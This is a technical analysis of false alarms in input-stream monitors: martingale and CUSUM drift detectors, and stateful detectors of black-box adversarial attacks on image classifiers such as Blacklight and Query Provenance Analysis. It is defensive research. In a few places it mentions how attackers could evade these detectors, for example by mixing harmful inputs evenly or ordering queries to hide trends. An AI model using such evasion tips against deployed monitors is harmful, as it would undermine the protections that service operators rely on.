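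Discussion topics often last for several days, so correlation may have contributed to the alarms. But the discussion also really changed during those months. The baseline may also have overfit. If it estimated the normal variation of 20 features from the same 50 days that set its threshold, later days would look more unusual than they were. One of the two statistics in the new detector raised five alarms, while three other baselines raised none. Calculating a false-positive rate from these counts would require knowing on which days an alarm was correct.

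### A martingale that bets against exchangeability

An exchangeability martingale turns a test of exchangeability into a betting game. Imagine a gambler who starts with \$1 and bets on every input that its conformal p-value will be small. If the inputs are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, provided that the detector ranks each input among all those so far and breaks ties at random. After a p-value of $p$, a simple bet multiplies the gambler's money by

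$$a\,p^{a-1},\qquad 0<a<1.$$

When the p-values are uniform, this factor averages $\int_0^1 a\,p^{a-1}\,dp=1$, so the game is fair, which is the defining property of a martingale. With $a=0.5$, a p-value of 1% multiplies the money by 5, one of 25% leaves it unchanged, and one of 100% halves it.

The detector raises an alarm when the money reaches, say, \$100. By Ville's inequality, money that starts at \$1 in a fair game and never goes below zero has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching \$100. This limit holds however long the stream is, which makes the method attractive for monitoring.

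Correlated frames break the guarantee, because the gambler can win the same bet many times. Suppose each scene lasts 100 frames that all have the same p-value, and the p-values of different scenes are independent and uniform. This is roughly true once a camera has seen many scenes. A scene with a p-value of 10% then multiplies the gambler's money by 1.58 in each frame, or by about $8\times10^{19}$ over the whole scene.

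The chance of a false alarm has a simple formula in this example. For scenes of $m$ frames, the $m$th root of the money changes by one fair bet per scene. An alarm requires this root to reach $100^{1/m}$, and when it does, it overshoots to twice that level on average. If it never gets there, it shrinks towards zero. Because the game is fair, the average outcome must equal the starting value of 1, so

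$$P(\text{false alarm})\times 2\times100^{1/m}=1.$$

The probability is 0.5% for independent frames ($m=1$) but 48% for scenes of 100 frames. An operator may also want to restart the game at \$1 whenever the money falls below \$1. Otherwise, a long quiet period leaves the gambler with almost nothing, and a later change takes much longer to detect. With these restarts, every scene with a p-value below about 23% raises an alarm.

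These alarms are statistically correct. Frames that arrive scene by scene are not exchangeable, and a high martingale value is strong evidence of that. But the martingale tests the null hypothesis that every order of the inputs is equally likely, while the operator wants to know whether the inputs are harmless. Shuffling the same frames would usually prevent the alarm without changing any of them. If an attacker mixes harmful inputs evenly into the stream from the start, the stream can stay exchangeable, and the martingale is then unlikely to raise an alarm.

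### Monitors for vehicles

In *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) point out that martingale methods don't apply directly to vehicles and similar systems because those systems' inputs are correlated in time. The paper's two monitors still use a martingale formula, but only as a score that rises when many p-values are small.

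The first monitor compares each camera image with several reconstructions by a neural network. Each reconstruction gives one p-value. The monitor combines these p-values into a martingale value and feeds its logarithm into CUSUM. The second monitor uses another network to calculate one p-value per frame, combines the p-values from the latest 10 to 20 frames, and compares the result with a fixed threshold.

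To choose the length of this window, Cai and Koutsoukos measured the autocorrelation of the scores. In the braking test described below, the autocorrelation fell below 0.1 for scores more than nine frames apart, so they chose windows of at least ten frames. The frames inside a window are still dependent, because most of them are much less than ten frames apart. To get nearly uncorrelated scores, the monitor would have to use only about every tenth frame.

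They tested the monitors on a simulated emergency braking system trained in little or no rain. It processes 20 frames a second, and a typical episode lasts about seven seconds. Of 200 episodes, 108 stayed within the training conditions and 92 had heavier rain. The monitors raised false alarms in zero to two of the 108 harmless episodes, depending on the version and its settings. On average, the monitors detected the heavier rain after 12 to 24 frames.

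These are good results, but Cai and Koutsoukos apparently chose the thresholds on the same 200 episodes, and the harmless episodes total only about 13 minutes of driving. Even if they had chosen the thresholds in advance, zero false alarms in 13 minutes would be compatible with a rate of up to 14 an hour. If the monitor runs only during emergency braking, the rate per episode is more relevant, and its 95% upper limit would be about 3%. A monitor that runs continuously needs a longer test, because CUSUM's sum restarts with each episode and so never accumulates evidence for more than a few seconds.

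In one harmless episode, the first network reconstructed a speed-limit sign poorly, so the p-values fell as the car approached the sign and recovered after the car had passed it. The martingale value rose when the p-values fell and dropped when they recovered. A single sign had affected several consecutive frames, but a martingale counts each frame as separate evidence.

The thresholds also suggest that the p-values were far from independent. In one setting, the second monitor combined 20 frames and used a threshold of 16, apparently for the natural logarithm of the martingale value. If the p-values were independent and uniform, at most one harmless window in nine million would exceed this threshold. The harmless episodes contained only about 15,000 windows, yet one window caused a false alarm. Correlation is a likely cause, but the paper's formula can also give a p-value of exactly zero,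 which makes the martingale value infinite.

CUSUM seems to have reduced false alarms in these experiments. Without it, the first monitor's martingale values for harmless and rainy frames overlapped by about 32%, so Cai and Koutsoukos expected a simple threshold on those values to raise many false alarms. Accumulating evidence can therefore reduce false alarms even on correlated frames, if the developer sets the threshold on realistic sequences.

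### What it costs to correct for correlation

One remedy is to model the correlation and monitor only the part of each score that the model can't predict. For an AR(1) stream, the detector replaces each score with the residual $X_t-\mu-\varphi(X_{t-1}-\mu)$. These residuals are independent, so the usual thresholds for window averages and CUSUM work again.

However, the model also predicts most of a lasting change. If all scores rise by $\delta$, the first residual rises by the full $\delta$, but later ones rise by only $(1-\varphi)\delta$. The residuals have a variance of $(1-\varphi^2)\sigma^2$, because the other $\varphi^2\sigma^2$ of a score's variance comes from the previous score. Relative to their standard deviation, the lasting part of the change is

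$$\frac{(1-\varphi)\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{1-\varphi^2}}=\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{1-\varphi}{1+\varphi}}.$$

For $\varphi=0.8$, the change is a third of its original size in every residual after the first. Averaging residuals over a window therefore loses as much sensitivity as averaging the original scores and correcting the threshold. The change is easier to notice in the first residual than in the original scores, so using residuals works best for large, sudden changes.

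The model also has to be accurate. If the true $\varphi$ is 0.8 but the developer uses 0.7, some correlation remains in the residuals, and a three-sigma alarm on a long window fires 2.1% of the time instead of 0.13%. If the developer uses 0.9, the alarm almost never fires, but the detector becomes much less sensitive.

Thinning the stream is simpler. The detector uses only every $j$th input, which reduces the correlation between neighbours from $\varphi$ to $\varphi^j$. With $\varphi=0.8$, keeping one score in eleven reduces it to 0.09. The three-sigma alarm then fires on 0.3% of long windows, still twice the nominal rate. Over the same period, the standard deviation of the average of the remaining scores is 20% larger than that of the average of all scores. Discarding inputs is therefore less efficient than using them all with a correct threshold. Thinning also doesn't help if every input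 in the window comes from the same user.

A developer can avoid modelling the correlation by running the detector on harmless recordings in their original order and raising the threshold until ARL₀ is high enough. In the CUSUM example, raising the threshold from 5 to 13 increases ARL₀ on the four-frame scenes from 117 to 2,237 frames, close to the original 2,265. It also slows detection. If the sum starts at zero and every frame becomes odd, the alarm comes after 13 frames instead of five. Thinning the input to the first frame of each scene and using a threshold of 4 gives the same ARL₀ and delay in this example, because the discarded frames are exact copies.

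The main drawback of this approach is that it needs a lot of data. If false alarms are rare and roughly independent of each other, estimating ARL₀ to within about 20% takes 25 of them. For a target of one false alarm a month, the developer needs about two years of harmless recordings. Using several cameras is faster, but the estimate is less precise because the cameras differ from each other and share the same weather. Short clips are a poor substitute for long recordings because the sum resets to zero at the start of each clip.

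Conditioning on context works differently, because it removes a known cause of the correlation. Cobb and Van Looveren let the operator name a context variable, such as the time of day, whose distribution may change without an alarm. Their method works as follows:

1. Record the context of every reference input and every recent input.
2. Estimate how the two distributions differ at each context, using a regression that learns from inputs with similar contexts.
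3. Average the squared differences over the contexts in the recent window. At night, the test therefore compares night images with night images.
4. Train a classifier to estimate the probability that an input with a given context belongs to the recent window. Relabel the inputs at random with these probabilities, recompute the statistic many times, and use the results to calculate a p-value.

The last step replaces the ordinary permutation test, which assigns labels at random and so spreads the night images evenly over both samples. Compared with these random labellings, the real one would look unusual just because it is night.

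This requires reference data for every context in the recent window, and the operator must decide which changes are acceptable. Cobb and Van Looveren suggest, as one option, conditioning on the model's own predictions, so that a higher frequency of some predictions causes no alarm. An attack using many ordinary-looking inputs of one class could then go unnoticed.

The method also assumes that inputs are independent once their contexts are known. But two frames taken a second apart at night can share a parked van as well as darkness. Suppose lighting explains 60% of the variance of normally distributed scores, the scene explains 20%, and the rest is independent noise. For a window of 100 frames from one scene under constant lighting, a three-sigma alarm that ignores the correlation fires 37% of the time. If the detector removes the effect of lighting completely, the remaining scores still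 have a correlation of 0.5 within the scene, and the alarm fires 34% of the time.

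## Why do detectors of similar queries flag harmless repetition?

Some detectors protect image classifiers by flagging queries that closely resemble earlier ones. They work because attackers searching for a misclassified image usually send thousands of near-copies, but so do security cameras. Two well-known detectors flag about 0.1% of queries or fewer on collections of separate images. When one of them, Blacklight, received sequences of camera stills, it flagged at least 96 out of 100. Retuning Blacklight removed these false alarms, but it then missed about half of the attacks.

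### Why attacks consist of near-copies

An adversarial example is an image with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Many attackers can't see inside the classifier, so they send it images and learn from the answers. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, give two reasons why these images resemble each other. The attack moves in small steps from one candidate image to the next. The attacker also learns little from a label alone about which step to take, and so tries many random variations of each candidate. In their tests, two standard attacks needed on average about 14,700 and 325,000 queries per adversarial example.

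*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) found that consecutive attack queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer to each other than harmless images were. However, the harmless images were 2,000 random pairs from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Harmless consecutive frames from a fixed camera are also far closer to each other than two random photographs, so the comparison doesn't show that closeness separates attacks from harmless traffic in general.

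### Stateful Detection: fifty neighbours from one user

Chen and colleagues' detector, Stateful Detection, keeps a history of each user's queries. A neural network $E$ turns every image into a list of 256 numbers, and its training gives similar-looking images similar lists. When a new query $x$ arrives, the detector finds the $k=50$ most similar images in that user's history, $x_{(1)},\dots,x_{(50)}$, and averages their distances:

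$$\bar d(x)=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50}\lVert E(x)-E(x_{(j)})\rVert_2.$$

It flags the query if this average is below a threshold. The service can then clear the history and close the account.

The detector needs 50 past queries, so the 51st is the first it can flag. Both standard attacks caused about one alarm per 51 queries, the highest rate the design allows. A fixed camera sending images of an empty corridor would almost certainly cause alarms at the same rate. At ten frames a second, the first alarm would come after about five seconds. If the service cleared the history after each alarm but left the account open, there would be about 700 alarms an hour.

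Less extreme repetition can also trigger a flag, because the detector averages the distances to the 50 neighbours. If a user's ordinary images are twice the threshold distance apart, slightly more than 25 nearly identical photographs bring the average below the threshold, even if the other neighbours are ordinary images.

Chen and colleagues also trained the network to treat slightly shifted, rotated or brightened versions of an image as similar, so that attackers can't use such changes to evade detection. This probably also makes the detector more likely to flag harmless repetition, such as when a seller photographs one product many times from slightly different positions and in different light.

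Chen and colleagues set the threshold using CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training images. They chose it so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training set, or 50 images, if the whole set arrived as a random stream. They add that a lower rate may be necessary in practice. They list the secrecy of the model and the restriction to images among the limitations, but not harmless users who repeat themselves. The paper also doesn't discuss video or duplicate images.

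The 0.1% rate also depends on the length of the history, even when images are independent, because adding images to a history can only bring the 50 nearest ones closer. Chen and colleagues calculate that a user who sends images at the maximum rate of Google's image-recognition service for 100 hours would send 10.8 million. That is 216 times the size of the training set, so the false-positive rate per query would be higher than 0.1% for such a user and lower for users with short histories.

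### Blacklight: one match from any user

Blacklight needs only one similar query, and that query can come from any account. Li and colleagues chose this design because an attacker can spread an attack over many accounts. The detector processes each image as follows:

1. Round the pixel values in steps of 50, so that the usual 256 levels become six and most small differences disappear.
2. Write the image as one long row of values and slide a window along it, one value at a time. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a window of 20 values has 3,053 positions.
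3. Turn the contents of each window into a number with a secure hash function. Identical windows get identical numbers, while windows that differ in a single value get unrelated ones.
4. Keep the 50 highest numbers as the image's fingerprint.
5. Flag the image if its fingerprint shares more than 25 numbers with any stored fingerprint.

The service empties the database periodically, for example once a day. Until then, every harmless image that closely resembles an earlier one triggers an alarm. If harmless queries come in groups of $m$ images that match each other and nothing else, the detector flags all but the first in each group, so the false-positive rate per query is

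$$1-\frac{1}{m}.$$

This is 50% for pairs and 90% for groups of ten. The order of arrival doesn't matter, because the detector searches the whole database. A test on shuffled video would therefore reveal the problem, which it would not do for the detectors in the previous section. The problem would not appear in a test on separate photographs.

Matches between users also cause false alarms. Two customers may upload the same stock photograph, or thousands of people may share the same news picture. In the version of the paper published in 2022, Li and colleagues give Facebook's content moderation, which processes about 300 million images a day, as an example of the scale a defence should handle. If 1% of those images closely matched an earlier one from the same day, Blacklight would flag 3 million harmless images a day.

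The 2022 version also applies the method to text classification. Templated prompts could cause the same problem there, because prompts from the same template share long runs of identical text.

### How similar must two frames be?

Li and colleagues derive a limit on the probability that Blacklight flags a pair of images. Suppose each image has $N$ hashes, of which $D$ differ between the two images and $N-D$ are the same. Hash values are effectively random, so the 50 highest are a random sample of an image's hashes. On average, the number of shared hashes in each fingerprint is

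$$50\left(1-\frac{D}{N}\right).$$

A shared hash counts as a match only if it is among the 50 highest for both images. The number of matches is therefore the smaller of two counts: the shared hashes in one fingerprint and the shared hashes in the other. Each count follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. Both counts must exceed 25 for an alarm, and the probability of this is at most the probability that one of them does:

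$$P(\text{flag})\le\sum_{k=26}^{50}\frac{\binom{N-D}{k}\binom{D}{50-k}}{\binom{N}{50}}.$$

For CIFAR-10 images, with $N=3{,}053$, the bound rises steeply:

| Hashes in common | Average number in each fingerprint | Upper bound on the probability of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 | 0.09% |
| 40% | 20 | 5.6% |
| 50% | 25 | 44% |
| 60% | 30 | 90% |
| 70% | 35 | 99.8% |

The actual probability is close to the upper bound, which alone wouldn't show that the detector flags similar frames. When two frames share 70% of their hashes, each count has about a 0.2% chance of being 25 or lower, so both exceed 25 at least 99.5% of the time. Frames that share 30% of their hashes almost never trigger an alarm.

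Frames from a fixed camera can share 70% of their hashes. For 224 × 224 pixel ImageNet photographs, Blacklight uses windows of 50 values. If a square object that fills a quarter of the picture appears in only one of two frames, and the background stays the same after rounding, about 29% of the windows change. The other 71% of the hashes still match, so the detector almost certainly flags the second frame. Sensor noise across the whole picture can reduce the overlap much more, because one changed value alters every window that contains it.

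The bound applies equally to attacks and harmless queries, since it depends only on how many hashes differ. Li and colleagues predict few false alarms because they assume that $D$ is much larger for harmless pairs than for attack pairs. That assumption is reasonable for unrelated photographs, but $D$ can be as small for neighbouring video frames as it is for an attack.

### What Blacklight's low false-positive rate covers

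Li and colleagues measured a false-positive rate below 0.1% per query on the complete test sets of four standard datasets, which contain between 10,000 and 50,000 images each. These images were collected for testing classifiers and may not resemble what users send. To achieve a desired false-positive rate, they suggest setting the matching threshold by how much the images in the classifier's training data differ from each other. This method has the same weakness if the training data contain few near-copies, since users may send many. The 2020 paper doesn't discuss video or duplicate images, and the 2022 version repeats that benign queries "rarely share this level of similarity".

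A larger database also gives unrelated images more chances to match. If 10,000 test images arrive one after another, the detector compares each with an average of 5,000 earlier ones. With a million stored fingerprints, it makes 200 times as many comparisons per image. If chance matches were spread evenly over all images, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would rise to about 18%. The real increase may be much smaller, because the measured rates were below 0.1% and the matches may involve a few unusual images, such as those with large plain backgrounds. A test set of 10,000 images is too small to show how large the increase would be.

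Some attackers vary their queries more to avoid a match, and a defender can respond by requiring less similarity to flag a query. Li and colleagues found that lowering the threshold from 25 matching hashes to 15 raised the false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 0.0% to 0.74% per query. The increase could be much greater for moderately similar frames. For two frames that share 30% of their hashes, the upper bound on the probability of a flag rises from 0.09% to 43%.

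When Blacklight flags a query, Li and colleagues prefer to reject only that query and leave the account open. They argue that false positives then have little impact on harmless users, which is true for a user who loses one query in a thousand. But if a user classifies frames from a fixed camera, the service would answer the first frame and refuse nearly all later ones until the scene changed.

### A test with harmless repetition

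Lee and colleagues tested Blacklight on harmless sequences that repeat themselves. They used 100 sequences of 50 queries for each of four types:

- attacks, with 20 sequences from each of five attack methods
- random images from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet
- copies of one image with random noise added
- successive stills from a camera

They ran Blacklight with its recommended settings and with settings tuned for accuracy. The table shows how many of the 100 sequences of each type it flagged.

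| Dataset and settings | Attacks | Random images | Noisy copies | Camera stills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, default | 100 | 0 | 97 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, tuned | 53 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet, default | 100 | 18 | 76 | 96 |
| ImageNet, tuned | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With its default settings, Blacklight hardly distinguishes camera stills from attacks. Tested only on random CIFAR-10 images, it would have detected every attack and raised no false alarms. Lee and colleagues' own detector, which adds a second test, flagged all the attacks and none of the harmless sequences.

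The camera result convincingly shows that the failure occurs, but it is weaker evidence of how often. The 100 sequences probably come from only a few cameras, so they are far from 100 independent tests. A camera with a busier scene or a noisier sensor might cause fewer false alarms. The test also doesn't cover Stateful Detection, which needs 51 queries before it can flag anything, because each sequence has only 50.

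The 18 flagged sequences of random ImageNet images are surprising, because these images are supposed to be unrelated. If one flagged query is enough to flag a sequence, and each query independently has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, only about 5% of 50-query sequences should be flagged. A rate of 18% per sequence corresponds to about 0.4% per query, at least four times what Li and colleagues reported. Differences in implementation could explain this, as could fingerprints left in the database from earlier sequences.

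### Which false-positive rate?

Lee and colleagues combine the three harmless types into one false-positive rate per sequence, which is 66% for CIFAR-10 and 63% for ImageNet with the default settings. These rates depend on having equal numbers of each type. If 90% of a service's harmless sequences were random images, 5% noisy copies and 5% camera stills, the same results would give a rate of about 10% for CIFAR-10 and 25% for ImageNet. For a service that processes only camera footage, the rates would be 100% and 96%. An operator therefore needs the separate counts for each type to weight them by the service's own traffic.

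The paper's accuracies for default Blacklight, 0.26 on CIFAR-10 and 0.28 on ImageNet, also don't match the counts. On CIFAR-10 the detector classified 100 attacks and 103 harmless sequences correctly, so its accuracy was 203/400, or 0.51. On ImageNet it was 210/400, or 0.53. The printed values are 103/400 and 110/400, rounded, so they apparently leave out the detected attacks.

The accuracies for the tuned version, 0.88 and 0.85, are correct, so tuning does improve accuracy, but by less than the paper suggests. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because a detector that never raises an alarm would score 0.75 on the same sequences.

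In a separate test, Lee and colleagues mixed 5,000 random images, 2,000 camera stills and the first 50 queries from each of 20 attacks. They define the true-positive rate as the share of flagged queries that belong to an attack, and the false-positive rate as the share that do not. The usual definitions instead divide flagged attack queries by all attack queries, and flagged harmless queries by all harmless queries. Under the paper's definitions, the two rates must add up to 1, but Blacklight with default settings averages 0.97 and 0.31 on CIFAR-10, so at least one of these figures must follow a different definition.

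The number of false alarms depends heavily on what the 31% measures. If all 20 attacks were in one stream, it contained 1,000 attack queries, of which Blacklight caught about 970. There were then about 440 false alarms if 31% of all flagged queries were harmless, but about 2,170 if Blacklight flagged 31% of the 7,000 harmless queries.

The larger number seems more plausible, because camera stills made up 29% of the harmless queries and Blacklight had flagged every sequence of CIFAR-10 camera stills in the other test. But it doesn't explain why the reported false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 varies from 0.21 to 0.47 depending on the attack in the stream, even though the harmless traffic had the same composition each time.

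### What tuning can and can't fix

Lee and colleagues tuned Blacklight by searching for the most accurate settings. Half of all their test sequences were noisy copies or camera stills, so if the search used a similar mix, it strongly favoured settings that ignore repetition. The tuned version rounds pixel values in smaller steps. Small differences between images then survive the rounding and change the hashes, so camera stills no longer match each other, and neither do many attack queries.

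Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is. On CIFAR-10, default Blacklight made 197 errors, all false alarms, while the tuned version made 47, all missed attacks. If a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the default settings are better on these 400 sequences. Harmless sequences make up a much larger share of real traffic than of this test set, which favours the tuned version. Settings between these two might detect most attacks with few false alarms, but the paper reports no results for any.

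Tuning can't prevent false alarms on exact copies. Two identical images have identical fingerprints, however finely the detector rounds the pixel values, so they match on all 50 hashes. Exact copies are common in ordinary traffic, for example when a program resends an image after a timeout or two people upload the same file. The tuned version flagged no harmless sequences in the test, but none of those sequences contained exact copies, so the result doesn't apply to them.

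A developer could exempt exact copies at little risk, because an attacker learns nothing from sending the same image twice to a classifier that always gives the same answer. The exemption wouldn't cover copies that differ slightly because of compression or resizing, and Blacklight can't distinguish those from attack queries by similarity alone.

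## Can a second test separate harmless repetition from an attack?

A second test can separate harmless repetition from an attack if it measures something other than similarity that differs between the two. Lee and colleagues combine a similarity check with a test for patterns over time in the classifier's confidence. Their detector flagged all 200 attack sequences and none of 600 harmless ones across two datasets. However, the second test works only if confidence on harmless frames shows no such pattern, so fading light or an approaching car could trigger it.

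### How the two-phase detector works

The first phase resembles Blacklight, which looks for stretches of pixel values that match earlier images. It also sorts similar queries into groups:

1. Add a secret offset to the pixel values and round them in steps of 80, with some randomness in the rounding.
2. Pick 45 windows of 20 values at random from a CIFAR-10 image, or 75 windows of 50 values from an ImageNet image.
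3. Call the query similar if more than 33 of its windows match earlier ones, or more than 7 for ImageNet.
4. Compare the query with each existing group to decide which one it belongs to.
5. When a group gains a query and has at least 15, pass it to the second phase.

The second phase takes the class the classifier predicted for the group's first query and lists the probability the classifier gave that class for each query in the group. An attacker tries to change the classifier's answer step by step, so successive probabilities tend to be correlated.

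The Ljung–Box test measures this correlation. If $r_k$ is the autocorrelation of the $n$ probabilities at lag $k$, the test statistic over $h$ lags is

$$Q=n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{r_k^2}{n-k}.$$

If the values are independent, $Q$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $h$ degrees of freedom, which gives the p-value. The detector flags the group if the p-value is below 0.025.

Lee and colleagues chose this threshold by comparing sequences from one attack method with sequences of random images. With 15 queries per sequence, the test flagged every attack and 2% of the harmless sequences. At a threshold of 0.01, it flagged no harmless sequences but only 52% of attacks. The 2% is close to the nominal 2.5%, as expected, because randomly drawn images are independent, but for the same reason this comparison can't show how the test behaves on video.

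### Results on sequences and mixed streams

The 300 harmless sequences per dataset were the random images, noisy copies and successive camera stills from the Blacklight test. Lee and colleagues credit the second phase with preventing any false alarms on the sequences of similar images.

The lack of false alarms is surprising. Each noisy copy has fresh random noise, so the classifier's confidence in one copy is independent of its confidence in the others, but the second test should still flag about 2.5% of such sequences by chance. If all 200 sequences of noisy copies had reached that test, the probability of no false alarms would be only 0.6%. Perhaps many never formed a group of 15 queries, in which case the first phase helped prevent false alarms. Lee and colleagues don't report how many sequences reached the second phase.

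They also tested the detector on mixed streams of random images, camera stills and attack queries. The average false-positive rate was 0.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on ImageNet, compared with 0.31 and 0.42 for default Blacklight. The detector found nearly all of the attack queries. Like the Blacklight figures, the 0.06 could mean two things: about 60 false alarms or about 420 if one stream contained all 20 attacks.

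Another reason the mixed streams are weak evidence about cameras is that Lee and colleagues shuffled the camera stills but kept each attack's queries in order. Shuffling removes any trend in the classifier's confidence, which is what the second test is designed to detect. Footage in its original order could cause many more false alarms. The separate test on successive stills is therefore much more informative, although its sequences had only 50 frames.

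### When confidence drifts on harmless frames

Lee and colleagues assume that confidence in clean frames is independent over time, and they illustrate this by plotting one sequence of camera stills next to an attack. But neighbouring frames often share the same objects, light and camera position, which can all affect confidence.

The test needs surprisingly little correlation to raise an alarm. Lee and colleagues don't state how many lags they use. With one lag, a p-value below 0.025 requires $Q>5.02$, so the test flags a group when

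$$|r_1|>\sqrt{\frac{5.02\,(n-1)}{n(n+2)}}.$$

Suppose confidence drifts steadily in one direction, with independent noise on top. The table shows how large the total drift must be for the test to flag about half of such sequences:

| Frames | Lag-one correlation that triggers a flag | Total drift, in standard deviations of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.53 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.5 |

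For example, if random noise moves the confidence by about one percentage point, a drift of 2.4 points over 50 frames is enough. A slow zoom, fading light or an approaching object could cause this. Autocorrelation ignores scale, so if the noise is small enough, a drift from 99.90% to 99.85% gives the same test result as a drift from 90% to 40%.

A stricter threshold would not solve the problem. A perfectly steady drift over 15 frames has a lag-one correlation of 0.8 and a p-value of about 0.0006. Only 17% of the 15-query attack sequences had p-values below 0.005, so the steady drift looks more suspicious than at least 83% of the attacks.

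A sudden change in confidence can also trigger the test. Suppose a user uploads a photograph eight times, then uploads a compressed version eight times, and the classifier is slightly less confident about the compressed version. The lag-one autocorrelation is 0.81, above the limit of 0.51 for 16 queries. If all 16 uploads were identical, the confidence would have no variance, so the autocorrelation would be undefined and the result would depend on how the software handles division by zero.

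Research on video recognition often assumes that frames are correlated. In *Recognition of Visual Dynamical Processes*, Chaudhry and Vidal describe a standard model in which a hidden state evolves from frame to frame, and each frame is a linear function of this state plus noise. If changes in the picture are small, the classifier's confidence is roughly a linear function of the picture, so correlation in the state makes the confidence correlated too. Suppose the state's correlation between neighbouring frames is 0.9 and the state explains half the variance of the confidence. The confidence then has a lag-one correlation of 0.45, and the test would flag roughly half of all 50-frame sequences. The independence assumption is reasonable only if noise explains much more of the confidence's variance than the state does.

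Even if confidence were independent, a long stream would cause false alarms, because the detector tests a group again whenever it grows. The detector drops the oldest queries from a group that gets too long. If it keeps the latest 50 and a camera sends ten frames a second, an hour of footage contains 720 windows that don't overlap, and the test would flag about 18 of them by chance. The chance of at least one false alarm in the first eight and a half minutes is over 90%. The detector also tests all the overlapping windows in between, which can only raise that chance. Evaluating the detector on sequences of 50 frames would reveal little of this problem.

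### Where the camera stills came from

Lee and colleagues don't say how many distinct videos the 100 sequences of camera stills came from. They cite *Probabilistic Kernels for the Classification of Auto-Regressive Visual Processes* (Chan and Vasconcelos, 2005) as the source of the stills. "Auto-regressive" in that title means that each video frame is modeled as depending on earlier ones.

The stills probably include frames from a collection of highway videos. The collection contains 254 clips of 42 to 52 frames each, according to *Extrinsic Methods for Coding and Dictionary Learning on Grassmann Manifolds* (2014). One fixed camera in Seattle recorded all of them over two days, according to *Video Contents Understanding using Deep Neural Networks* (2020) and *TrafficCAM* (2022). The mixed streams used stills from two video datasets, so the sequences may include a second source.

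If this identification is right, the 100 sequences come from very few cameras. Even if the sequences were independent, zero false alarms would give a 95% confidence upper limit of about 3% on the false-alarm rate, and that limit would apply only to similar sequences from the same cameras. The corresponding limit on the share of new cameras with a false alarm is 95% if the sequences came from one camera and 78% if they came from two.

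The highway clips may also be unusually easy for the second test. *Video Contents Understanding using Deep Neural Networks* reports corrupted frames and sudden jumps between frames. One corrupted frame can change the classifier's confidence so much that it accounts for most of the variance and hides a smaller trend in the other frames. At ten frames a second, 50 frames last five seconds, long enough for a car to approach but too short for the light to fade.

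### What the second test could miss

The second test cannot distinguish some parts of an attack from harmless inputs. Within a batch of random variations of one image, the classifier's confidence values are independent of one another, just as they are for the noisy copies that Lee and colleagues count as harmless. The correlation comes from the steps between batches. If a batch is larger than the group the detector keeps, that group may contain only independent values.

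Lee and colleagues used the first 50 queries of each attack, so their results don't show how often the test would flag a later batch. They also tested an attack that adapts to the detector, but only against the first phase. An attacker who knows about the second phase could try ordering queries to hide the trend. This would be easier for attacks that choose many queries in advance than for attacks where every query depends on the previous answer.

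### Judging the shape of a group

*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead looks at how the queries in a group are connected. The detector adds each query to a graph and links it to the most similar earlier query if their similarity is at least the 90th percentile among about 1,000 harmless images. In an attack, the random variations link to the current image in a star shape, and each step starts a new star.

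The detector first gives every connected group a score, which is the sum of the similarities along its links. A group of $m$ queries has $m-1$ links, so with an average similarity of $\bar s$ its score is

$$(m-1)\,\bar s.$$

A camera that sends 1,000 similar frames can therefore get as high a score as an attack with 1,000 queries. The detector looks for unusually high scores with Grubbs's test, a standard test for outliers. The test subtracts the average score from the highest one and divides by the standard deviation. For 100 groups at the 1% significance level, the highest score counts as an outlier if the result exceeds 3.60.

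Whether the test flags a harmless camera then depends on the other traffic. Suppose some of the 100 groups are equally large and the rest are single images with a score of zero. The test flags all the large groups as outliers if there are seven or fewer, and none of them if there are eight or more. In the second case, it would also miss an attack of the same size.

A neural network then classifies each outlying group with enough queries as an attack or not, based on the group's shape. In experiments with one attack method, removing the network raised the average false-positive rate per query from roughly zero to 5.3%. But Li, Zhang and colleagues trained the network on graphs of attacks and graphs of randomly chosen harmless images. The training data apparently included no harmless video, so it had no examples of the structure that repeated frames produce.

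The main tests also used separate images as harmless traffic. Li, Zhang and colleagues mixed attack queries into images from four standard datasets so that attacks made up 1% of the stream. The detector found 96% of attack queries on average and flagged 0.04% of harmless ones. Blacklight flagged 0.77% of harmless queries, and PIHA, another detector that compares image hashes, flagged 0.17%.

A further test used harmless repetition. Li, Zhang and colleagues drew 100 random videos from YouTube Faces, a collection of 3,425 videos of people, and sent every frame as a query. They repeated this ten times and calculated the share of frames flagged:

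| Detector | False-positive rate per frame |
|---|---|
| Query Provenance Analysis | 0.23% |
| PIHA | 23.66% |
| Blacklight | 31.68% |

This is much better evidence than a test on separate images, because it covers many people and backgrounds. The improvement over the other two detectors is very large. But the average doesn't show how the false alarms were distributed across videos. If the videos were equally long, false alarms on 0.23% of frames in 1,000 draws could be a few frames from many videos or every frame of two or three.

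Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute the low rate to natural variation, such as changes in viewing angle, which splits a harmless video into several scattered groups. By the same reasoning, video from a fixed camera would be a harder case, because the viewing angle never changes. The evaluation also seems to have included only videos. Grubbs's test is less likely to single out a large group when the stream contains many of them, so a lone video user among people who send separate photographs could be flagged more often.

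The paper doesn't report whether the frames kept their original order, which could affect the shape of the graph. If they did, each frame will often link to the one before it and form a long chain. Shuffling makes the graph branch more, because the frame that came just before in the original video may not have arrived yet.

Another option is to examine how successive queries change. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) cites a 2025 paper, *Mind the Gap*, that detects attacks by analysing query updates. If an attacker adds independent noise to one image, each change between queries has a correlation of −0.5 with the next, because both changes contain the noise from the query they share, with opposite signs. A fixed camera with independent sensor noise produces the same correlation, so a detector would need another signal to distinguish the two, such as the size of the noise or what happens when the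 attacker takes a step.

### A limit on detection by distance

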